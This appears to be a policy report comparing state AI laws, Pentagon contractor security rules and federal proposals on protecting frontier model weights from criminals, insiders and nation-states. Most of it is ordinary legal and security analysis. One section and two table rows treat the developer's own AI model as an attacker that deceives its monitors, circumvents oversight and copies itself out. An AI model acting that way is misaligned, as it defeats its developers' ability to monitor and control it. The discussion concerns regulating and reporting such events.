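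Most criticism of SB 1047 concerned the whole bill, especially its cost and the advantage it might give Chinese companies. An online post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, raises both complaints but calls the clause on advanced persistent threats "the single biggest flaw". It quotes a version of the clause without the word "reasonable", which might have made developers fear that they had to keep out every such attacker. RAND had judged it impossible to keep out top-priority operations by the most capable states.

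The legislature's final wording resolves most of that objection, but a developer might still not have learned how much defense against a foreign intelligence service was reasonable until a court decided, perhaps after a theft. That uncertainty is a drawback, though many businesses already have open-ended duties of care, and regulators could have reduced it with guidance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it focused on a model's size instead of the risk of deploying it. That page does not list the security clause among his reasons, so the veto is weak evidence that a duty to defend against nation-states was politically impossible.

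### What the laws that passed require

California enacted SB 53 exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53's framework rules apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could therefore train a very capable model without having to describe how it protects the weights. SB 1047 would have covered such a laboratory, because its criteria included the cost of training rather than the developer's revenue.

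AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must address. The seventh is how the developer uses cybersecurity to stop "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. This covers tampering as well as theft, but not training data or research ideas.

"Internal or external parties" covers every human attacker, including foreign governments. The New York and Illinois texts use the same phrase, and both define a "person" as a private individual or nongovernmental body, so using "parties" instead of "persons" avoids accidentally excluding governments. But the phrase doesn't specify how strong an attacker the practices must stop, so a developer can address "external parties" with measures that would defeat only amateurs.

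The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could describe the weights, and so cover any model whose weights the developer keeps secret, or it could describe the model, in which case protection might end once customers can use the model over the internet. The first reading suits the law's purpose much better, since launching a model doesn't make its weights less valuable to a thief. A separate rule gives the second reading some support, because it requires developers to publish each model's "release date" and evidently covers models they offer only as a service.

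New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amendment that largely replaced it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's clause on model weights. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording gives a regulator a better basis for rejecting a single vague sentence on security, but no basis for requiring a defense against nation-states.

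Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three state laws share a core template. The main addition in the Illinois law is a yearly audit by an outside party. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed version covers unreleased weights.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
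|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Never took effect | Signed September 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Duty on weights | Have reasonable protections | Publish and follow a plan | Publish and follow a detailed plan | Publish and follow a plan |
| Attackers | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties |
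| A theft is reportable if | It demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | It results in death or injury | It results in death or injury | It results in death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |

### A duty to be secure and a duty to follow a plan

Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's security plan too weak even if the developer had followed it. The three enacted laws give a court little basis for that finding. A developer violates them by leaving the protection of weights out of its framework, by failing to follow the framework, or by making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The California legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't make due care a legal duty.

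Besides requiring disclosure, the laws make a company's own promises enforceable. Suppose a company's framework requires two people to approve any access to the weights, but an engineer regularly accesses them alone. The company could face a penalty under these laws even if nobody stole anything, whereas breaking a voluntary policy would risk only embarrassment.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. xAI now lists state-sponsored actors among those its security should address, so after a theft by a state, it would have more to explain than a company that names no attackers. A developer can also separate firm plans from recommendations in its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026, and leave defense against states among the recommendations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis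 for a de facto national standard. OpenAI's existing framework, which describes many security measures but doesn't name states, would probably satisfy the laws' clause on model weights.

The penalties are too small to explain much of a company's choice. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. Before the amendment, New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training computation for a first violation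 that caused serious harm, theft of property or an imminent threat to public safety. That would be up to $50 million for a model whose training computation cost $500 million.

A public finding that a company broke the law could hurt it more than the penalty. Publishing frameworks also puts some pressure on companies not to weaken their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company removed nation-state attackers from its framework, outsiders should be able to see the change and the reason for it, unless the company redacted them to protect its cybersecurity. It would still have to describe what kind of information it had redacted and why, as far as it safely could.

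### A state steals a model from a company that followed its plan

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to protect its model weights from criminal groups and dishonest employees, but says it doesn't aim to stop foreign intelligence services. The company installs every measure it promised. A month before it plans to launch a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a foreign intelligence service uses a chain of zero-days to copy the model's weights. The company discovers the theft the next day, and nobody has yet been hurt.

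If SB 1047 had become law, the company would probably have broken its security duty, because it had trained a dangerous model and made no attempt to stop a class of attacker that the bill specifically mentioned. Its best defense would be that its controls against criminals were also reasonable protection against states, perhaps because no affordable measure would have stopped this attack. A company that had tried and failed to stop states would have a much better case.

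The company would also have had 72 hours to report the theft to California's attorney general if the theft "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The company might argue that the risk hadn't increased because the state that stole the weights could already make such weapons. Anthropic used similar reasoning to exclude state attackers from its ASL-3 standard. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that a state can pass the weights on or lose them.

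The company did not violate SB 53 by losing the weights, because it published a plan and followed it. An attorney general could argue that a plan that ignores nation-states doesn't address "external parties", but criminals are external parties too, and the law sets no minimum standard for the controls.

SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the theft either, because it hasn't resulted in death or bodily injury. The law sets a separate 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death, but a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. If the stolen model later contributes to a death, the company has 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. The company may never find out, because a spy service is unlikely to disclose that it used the model for weapons research.

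The company doesn't have to announce the theft, but it can't lie about it. If it launches the model as planned, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks. Saying in the report that its weights remain secure would almost certainly violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages those risks. It is less clear whether the report could leave out the theft.

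The RAISE Act leads to the same result, with a 72-hour reporting deadline once someone is hurt. An early version published by the New York State Senate would have required earlier warning, because it counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* likewise lists unauthorized access to weights among the incidents that developers would have had to report within 72 hours. The amendment replaced this with California's requirement that someone be injured. The New York office that will administer the law may add reporting and publication rules, so it could perhaps restore the earlier warning requirement or make developers publish which attackers they plan for.

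Illinois also does not require stronger security or a report in this case. The company's next audit might mention the theft, but if the auditor found that the company had fully followed its framework, there would be no obvious violation to record.

The injury condition is hard to justify when a whole model is stolen. Governments could use an early warning to look for the stolen copy, patch systems the model might attack, or watch for purchases of dangerous materials, but a report after the first casualties is too late for much of this. Lawmakers had some reason to limit reporting, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder. SB 1047 excluded such cases by requiring an increase in risk rather than an injury. Fear of publicity is a weak reason for the condition, since all three laws exempt these reports from public records requests.

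### What an auditor can check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires an auditor to report whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and audits, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must provide unredacted documents but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. That is a sensible precaution, because someone could otherwise steal the developer's security plan from the auditor's laptop.

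An auditor can check specific promises even if the law doesn't specify which attackers the company must defend against. If a company promises two-person approval in its framework, the auditor can sample access records and count how many show only one name. The auditor can just as easily check whether the company encrypts every stored copy of the weights, or whether it investigated each alert about unusual copying. These checks would catch a company that wrote a good plan but didn't follow it.

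If the framework promises only "appropriate protection against external parties", the auditor has no definite standard to compare the controls with. One auditor might accept controls that stop ordinary criminals, while another might expect them to withstand attacks by a state. The industry group TechNet made a related complaint that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

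TechNet's complaint is fair for vague frameworks, but developers can largely solve the problem by naming the attackers they defend against. A company that aimed for RAND's SL3 could give an outside team the staff, time and budget of an OC3 attacker and let the auditor examine the results. SB 1047 would have dealt with the problem more directly by requiring developers to write their protocols objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. Its yearly audit would also have covered the duty to have reasonable protections. Of the laws that passed, New York's comes closest to requiring SB 1047's level of detail, but it doesn't require an audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers dropped that requirement from the final act.

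### Coverage of the five test attackers

The laws that passed are in one way stricter about attacker E, the developer's own AI system, than about spies. A developer's framework must explain how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, provided that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. If no one has been hurt, a developer could therefore have to report a model that tricked its monitors and copied itself out, but not a foreign intelligence service that took the same file.

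| Test attacker | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered by the duty to have reasonable protections | Covered as an external party; the developer decides how strong its protection is |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Covered as unauthorized access or misuse | Covered as an internal party, with no required measures |
| C. State service running mass phishing | Covered by reasonable protections | Covered as an external party; ordinary controls apply |
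| D. State service targeting the company | Covered as an advanced persistent threat, to a reasonable standard | Not excluded by law, but the developer can leave it out of its plan |
| E. The developer's own AI system | Escape of the weights reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm; developer must be able to shut the model down | Plan must address models that evade oversight; some deception reportable without an injury |

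## United States defense contractor rules as a precedent

The three state laws let each AI developer decide how strong an attacker to plan for, but Pentagon contractors have much less choice. The Pentagon decides how well a contractor must protect each piece of information based on its sensitivity, and writes the requirement into the contract. The rules for the most sensitive material are written on the assumption that a foreign intelligence service will try to steal it.

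In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to extend this system to the AI it buys. Seven months later, the Pentagon suspended most of the scheme it was introducing to check whether contractors comply.

### How the rules assign an attacker

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and many keep sensitive government information on their own computers, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The rules divide that information into four groups. The first three correspond to the levels of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security.

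| Information | Requirements | Attacker they are meant to address | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: routine non-public contract information | 15 basic requirements | None specified | Self-assessment every year |
| Level 2: controlled unclassified information | 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 | None specified | Self-assessment every three years, or an outside assessor if the information is defense-related |
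| Level 3: critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Advanced persistent threats | Pentagon assessors every three years |
| Classified information | Industrial security rules | Foreign intelligence services and the insiders they recruit | Government clearances and inspections |

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that isn't classified but that a law or government policy requires or allows agencies to safeguard, such as an engineering drawing of a weapon part. A standard contract clause in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect CUI by following SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents that affect their ability to do work the Pentagon considers operationally critical. By contrast,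 the state AI laws generally require developers to report a theft of weights only after somebody has been hurt.

NIST wrote SP 800-172 to protect information connected with critical programs or high-value assets. Its 35 extra requirements are designed specifically to address advanced persistent threats, and the Pentagon chose 24 of them for Level 3.

A Pentagon program manager, not the company, picks the level according to the sensitivity of the data the contract involves, and a company must meet that level to win the work. A contractor can't avoid Level 3 by arguing that it doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to attack it, an argument that a signatory of the European Code could make.

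The level is a better guide to how valuable the information is than to who is likely to try to steal it. GAO cites 2025 intelligence reports that nation-states were targeting defense contractors generally, and most of what contractors hold is less sensitive than Level 3 material. The Pentagon in effect accepts that a determined state may be able to steal some of the less sensitive material. The requirements are a list of measures, so a contractor that implements them all hasn't necessarily broken the rules if a spy still steals a drawing.

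The rules for classified work go further. Under the National Industrial Security Program, a company needs a facility clearance and must run an insider threat program, report suspicious contacts and use approved computer systems. The government also does some of the defensive work itself, especially the vetting. It checks whether foreign owners could influence the company, and it investigates employees before granting them the personal clearances they need, which normally go only to US citizens.

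### Ten years of self-assessment

Contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2016, but for years the Pentagon mostly accepted their claims of compliance without checking. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. Congress then ordered a common framework, and the Pentagon created CMMC.

According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the first version of CMMC, from 2020, had five levels and relied on outside assessors. After complaints about cost and complexity, the Biden administration cut it to three levels in 2021 and let more companies assess themselves. Writing the regulations took until 2025. The first phase, which requires only self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments were due to start a year later and Level 3 certification a year after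 that, with full implementation in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended every phase of the CMMC program after the first. It says that for now the program may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The Pentagon thus suspended Level 3, the only level aimed at advanced persistent threats, before it had generally taken effect. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told contractors to expect the Pentagon to remove Level 3 certification from existing contracts too.

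A reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18.

A contractor that assesses its own security can be sued under the False Claims Act if it knowingly misstates that security when it asks for payment. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case against two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that they had failed to implement required controls, keep proper security plans or assess themselves accurately. It didn't identify any theft or intrusion.

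The $13 million settlement is much larger than the $1 million maximum for a first violation under the state AI laws. But the alleged failures lasted almost seven years, from January 2018 to October 2024. If the allegations are true, the threat of a lawsuit didn't make these companies comply during that time.

These audits and lawsuits measure compliance, not how many thefts the rules prevented. A company could meet all 110 requirements and still lose its secrets to a capable intelligence service. But the audits and lawsuits do show that a rule requiring companies to defend against an attacker can be in force for years without anyone knowing whether they have installed the defenses.

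### Who pays and who helps

The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment alone would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration later estimated the whole cost of compliance at about $593,800 for a company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026).

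The second figure is about two-thirds of the first, which suggests that most of the cost comes from installing and documenting the controls. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies may differ. But if it is right, suspending outside assessments saves an honest contractor less than the headline figure implies, because the 110 requirements still apply. The suspension saves much more for a contractor that never installed the controls.

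There was also a shortage of assessors. More than 120,000 small companies would have depended on about 100 approved assessment organizations. If each company needed a new assessment every three years, each organization would have had to do about 400 a year. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. The Pentagon agreed to address the problem, and four months later it suspended the requirement.

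The Pentagon's main reason for the pause was that the cost was driving suppliers away. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that some small and mid-sized suppliers had told Reuters they were reconsidering defense work. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

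Some of the cost comes from the government's own mistakes. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, witnesses complain that officials mark information as sensitive inconsistently or unnecessarily, so companies have to secure whole packages of data because of a few documents. One five-person company received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment. Rules that use the type of information a company holds to decide which attackers it must defend against work only if somebody labels the information correctly. Labeling should be easier for model weights, which are identifiable files, than for research ideas.

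Many contractors are continuing with CMMC despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey in which 78 percent of respondents already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor or were still working toward CMMC certification. Only 23 percent of the prime contractors, which hire many of the smaller companies, said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. The survey comes from Redspin, whose vice president is a CMMC assessor, so it may be somewhat optimistic. Still, it suggests that large customers can keep requiring certification after the government relaxes its own requirement.

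In return for these duties, contractors can get free help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which shares intelligence about threats to defense companies and looks for weaknesses in their networks. GAO says these services can help a company meet some of the requirements, but only partially. It reports that about 1,600 participants used the services in August 2025, equal to less than 1 percent of the number of defense contractors. A separate Pentagon program of advice and training had 21,535 participating companies.

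Some people propose a similar bargain for AI, in which developers would get help in return for taking on duties. Nearly all defense contractors had duties, but few got help from the NSA. Helping frontier developers would be much easier, at least in numbers, because there are only a handful. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting.

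### The 2025 law on AI security

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, applies this approach to AI. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. The Pentagon should base the framework on existing ones, including CMMC, as far as it can. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text.

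The section calls the attackers "cyber threat actors" and doesn't mention states. But it tells the Pentagon to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may interest those attackers most. It also says the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which handle classified information or carry out intelligence and important military work. Congress almost certainly had more than criminals in mind when it set that standard.

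Security must be proportional to the risk that theft of the AI or tampering with it would pose to national security or foreign policy. The older rules also base protection on the stakes of a theft. The section covers weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to build the system, which is more than most company frameworks cover. It also applies to companies that store or host the AI for the Pentagon, so a cloud provider would have duties of its own. By contrast, Anthropic's critics and staff argued about whether its promises covered theft by cloud providers.

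The section is less clear about insiders. It mentions threats from "the workforce of the Department of Defense" but not from the contractor's own staff. The framework must address theft in general, which should include theft by an engineer who sells the weights, though the drafters could easily have made this explicit.

The section is also limited to AI that the Pentagon acquires. If the developer also sells the model to the public, both versions may have the same weights, and protecting one copy does little good if a spy can take the other. The section's definition covers all components involved in the system's development and deployment, which could include every copy. But the requirements must be "narrowly tailored", so the Pentagon could decide to cover only the copies that serve its own users.

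The contractor rules would probably not cover a more capable model that the developer keeps for internal research, such as Anthropic's Model 2, unless the developer used it to build the system the Pentagon bought. A foreign government might want such a model most.

Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to report on its progress but set no deadline for finishing the framework. The CMMC suspension came about four weeks after the report was due. Section 1513 still applies, but the Pentagon is now building its AI requirements partly on a program it is redesigning. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh better security against how much it would slow AI down. The Pentagon has just made a similar choice about CMMC, putting speed and a larger pool of suppliers ahead of outside checks.

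Section 6601 of the same law directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by "nation-state adversaries", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This guidance doesn't bind developers, and the provision that does lead to contract requirements doesn't name an attacker.

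### Whether the precedent fits AI developers

The Pentagon can set conditions for a missile drawing because it supplied the drawing or paid for it. The federal definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not get from the government or create for it. AI developers usually train their models with private money for their own customers, so the weights would generally not be CUI, even if they would be very useful to a foreign military.

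This difference affects how the government could impose a duty more than whether it should. A foreign government that steals a dangerous model can do the same harm with it regardless of who paid to train it. American law already reflects this for nuclear weapons, since the government has long interpreted the Atomic Energy Act as restricting weapon designs even if a private person worked them out independently. The government would probably need new legislation, rather than a purchasing rule, to cover models it hasn't bought.

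A purchasing rule also gives the government limited influence, since a company can avoid the rule by refusing the contract. Mitch and colleagues point out that this may discourage the government from setting strict requirements. The CMMC suspension supports their point, because the Pentagon relaxed its checks when suppliers started to leave. A frontier developer that sells mostly to the public could give up the Pentagon's business much more easily than a company that makes only missile parts.

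The complaints about cost apply much less to AI developers, though. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, $593,800 is about 0.1 percent of annual revenue. Protection against nation-states would cost far more than a CMMC certificate, but a frontier developer has far more money than a five-person supplier. The shortage of assessors should also matter less with perhaps a dozen companies to assess, although few people may be qualified to judge defenses against a foreign intelligence service.

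Selling to the public creates a more serious technical problem, because a commercial model has to stay connected to customers, while a contractor can lock a drawing in a room. The strict rules for classified work therefore suit an internal research model better. Section 1513 mostly gets this backwards, since it applies to models the Pentagon buys, many of which the developer also sells commercially, and probably misses most internal models.

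Frontier developers also employ many foreign nationals. If they had to follow the clearance rules, some of their best researchers could lose access to their own work and might join a competitor abroad. That would be a serious loss, and clearances don't reliably stop spies. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both American citizens with clearances, spied for Moscow for years. The unclassified rules have no general citizenship requirement, so the government could apply measures like those in SP 800-172 without excluding foreign staff.

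The contractor rules already cover information that contractors store on other companies' machines, so the number of data centers is a weaker objection than it first seems. One allegation against ILC was that it stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure that the provider met federal standards. But a provider can store encrypted documents without decrypting them, whereas it has to decrypt a model's weights somewhere in its hardware to run the model. Rules for frontier models would therefore need to protect the weights while they are in use, in every data center that runs the model for customers.

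Periodic certification also works poorly for AI. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has criticized CMMC for focusing on a company's security at a single point in time. A three-year certificate would be even less informative about a developer that changes its code every day and might train several generations of models before the next assessment. An outside assessor would still have to check the basic controls, but someone would also need to monitor access to model weights between assessments.

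The most transferable part of the precedent is that the government decides which attackers a contractor must defend against. A regulator could require protection against targeted state operations once a model passes a given capability threshold, just as a program manager requires Level 3 for critical information. The developer could not then choose to exclude states, though it might still dispute whether its model had passed the threshold.

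### Coverage of the five test attackers

| Test attacker | SP 800-171 (Level 2) | SP 800-172 (Level 3, suspended) | Classified work | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered by general controls | Covered | Covered | Covered as a cyber threat actor |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Covered in general terms | Covered in general terms | Covered by vetting and an insider threat program | Covered as theft; the insider clause refers only to the Pentagon's workforce |
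| C. State service running mass phishing | Ordinary controls apply | Covered | Covered | Covered as a cyber threat actor |
| D. State service targeting the company | No measures designed for it | Covered as an advanced persistent threat | Covered, including recruited insiders | Not named, but the top tier should resemble protection for national security systems |
| E. The developer's own AI system | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not named, though the framework must cover unintended exposure of AI systems |

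## Proposals for a federal duty to resist state attackers

The government would probably need a new law to make developers defend models that the Pentagon doesn't buy. In a 2025 RAND report, Mitch and colleagues describe what such a law could contain, along with three weaker alternatives. Since 2024, senators and AI companies have also proposed federal duties to secure model weights, but they have mostly avoided specifying how strong an attacker developers must stop.

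### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues studied American rules that require private organizations to protect dangerous materials or sensitive data. They count seven sets of rules in the text, but their table lists eight, which cover chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, unclassified defense information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

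They concluded that such rules need a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. If any of these is weak, fewer companies comply, as the Pentagon found with its contractors.

The report then sketches four approaches for AI and rates them.

| Option | Who must comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
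|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards ("SAFE-AI") | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use ("SecureAI") | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | High |

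These ratings are the researchers' judgments, since nobody has tried any of the three compliance schemes on AI developers. The researchers don't recommend any one option. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become.

SecureAI would require stronger protection than SAFE-AI for some models. A developer whose model analyzed Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, while SAFE-AI aims for SL3 and SL4. SecureAI still gets a lower security rating because a developer could avoid its requirements by not selling to the government. It might also have taken years for any developer to meet the requirements of its top tier, since RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

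### How SAFE-AI would work

Only SAFE-AI, of the four options, has the explicit goal of protecting all the most powerful models from nation-states. Under it, Congress would pass a law turning the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its major decisions.

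A developer's duties would depend on how much computation it used to train its models. Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would have to defend against nation-states. Between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, it would need baseline controls and a yearly audit. Below 10<sup>23</sup>, it would have to register its models, meet the baseline and certify its own compliance.

For the top tier, the regulator would specify results and let developers choose the methods. RAND's example is a standard that requires developers to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, stealing or tampering with the weights. Under a literal reading, any successful theft by a capable state would violate the standard, and no developer could safely promise to prevent every such theft. But a footnote says the standards would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, and even SL4 isn't designed to stop a state's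 top-priority operations. A law based on this model should therefore specify that a developer that reached SL4 hasn't broken the rule just because a more powerful operation succeeded.

Developers in the top two tiers would assess weaknesses in their systems, staff practices and suppliers, then submit a security plan. Inspectors would visit sites, interview executives and engineers, and compare the plan with what the company did. Unlike the three state laws, the proposal would require developers to report a theft even if nobody had been hurt, and would give them 72 hours to do so.

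Teams from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, could also try to break in. This is probably the most useful check, because a company can follow its plan and still be easy to steal from. But passing the test wouldn't prove that the company had reached SL4. Ten people working for two months would put in less than two person-years, while an OC4 operation would put in 100. Inside knowledge of the company's systems could make up some of the difference.

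A company that failed an inspection would usually get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, fines could range from $100,000 for a documentation gap to $10 million or more for systemic failures, plus perhaps $5 million a day. RAND suggests capping the total at a fixed share of revenue, such as 2 percent. At that rate, a $10 million fine would already reach the cap for a company with $500 million in revenue, so daily fines would add nothing. After the same initial fine, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined daily for 78 days before reaching its $400 million cap.

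The regulator could also halt the training or deployment of a frontier model after repeated or severe violations. A leading developer would probably fear this more than a fine.

RAND's "High" rating for compliance seems reasonable with these powers, but it depends on the government hiring enough inspectors.

### Which attackers the bills and blueprints name

| Text | Attackers named in the security duty | Level of protection | Main checks |
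|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SAFE-AI (2025) | Sophisticated nation-state actors, for the top tier | About SL3 to SL4 | Inspections and government penetration tests |
| Senate bill S. 5616 (2024) | None | Left to CISA | Reports to the Commerce Department, which could verify them |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Insiders | None | Yearly audits and periodic technical assessments |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | External and insider threats | None, but protection must grow with the harm a breach could do | Documents on request and regular penetration tests |

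Five senators, led by Mitt Romney, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) two weeks before that Congress ended, and the bill did not become law. It would have directed CISA to "develop or identify" standards for protecting model weights and other sensitive information, in coordination with the NSA and other agencies. Developers would have had to implement the standards or face fines of up to $1 million a day.

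The bill's findings warned that "terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes" could one day use advanced models to cause harm, but its security section didn't name any attackers. CISA could therefore have set a standard anywhere from ordinary commercial security to SL5. The NSA's involvement would have made a serious standard more likely. However, the bill set no deadline for writing one, although it gave officials a year to write most of its other rules. It also defined a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States", which might have excluded a model that a developer kept for internal research.

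CISA could not have protected against states just by copying existing standards. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standards for several important measures, such as monitoring how software interacts with the weights.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has one sentence on protecting weights, which calls for companies to implement "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights." The wording nearly matches the White House commitment OpenAI signed in 2023. The blueprint also proposes that CAISI-certified assessors periodically examine the security of the most capable developers. CAISI could set a specific level of protection through the standards for those assessments, but OpenAI doesn't propose one.

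OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), a critique with the same title as the blueprint, warns that Congress could do this before the federal standards and assessors exist, leaving the country with neither state nor federal rules on these risks. Khan points out that the yearly audit would test a company against its own framework. A company that planned only for criminals could presumably pass. She suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff might be able to assess them faster and more independently than private auditors.

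The blueprint's rule on what companies should report also has a gap. It covers incidents "involving deployed models" and gives unauthorized access to sensitive weights as an example, so a developer could argue that the rule didn't apply if a state stole a model before release.

Anthropic is more specific in the framework it published eight days later. It says weights are valuable targets for "sophisticated state actors", although the duty it proposes doesn't mention states. Developers would need a security program "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise". The program would have to cover the weights, the systems that train and run models, access by partners, and internal development.

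If a model would help a foreign government build weapons, a regulator could reasonably interpret "robust" as requiring protection against state attackers. Anthropic would then have to do more than it promises in its policy. But a developer could argue that "robust" means only as strong as current industry practice, and the framework doesn't specify which interpretation is correct.

This duty would also be enforced indirectly. Anthropic proposes civil penalties for failing to test models, publish a framework or report incidents, but doesn't list weak security among the violations. A regulator could intervene if a developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant remaining risk of catastrophe, and theft might contribute to that risk. Anthropic would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not it had caused an injury.

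In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act at about the same time. Khan's critique mentions its rules on reporting incidents and implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, but no duty to secure weights. Obernolte and Trahan also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was revising that bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte. The changes described there would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models, but wouldn't require a particular level of security.

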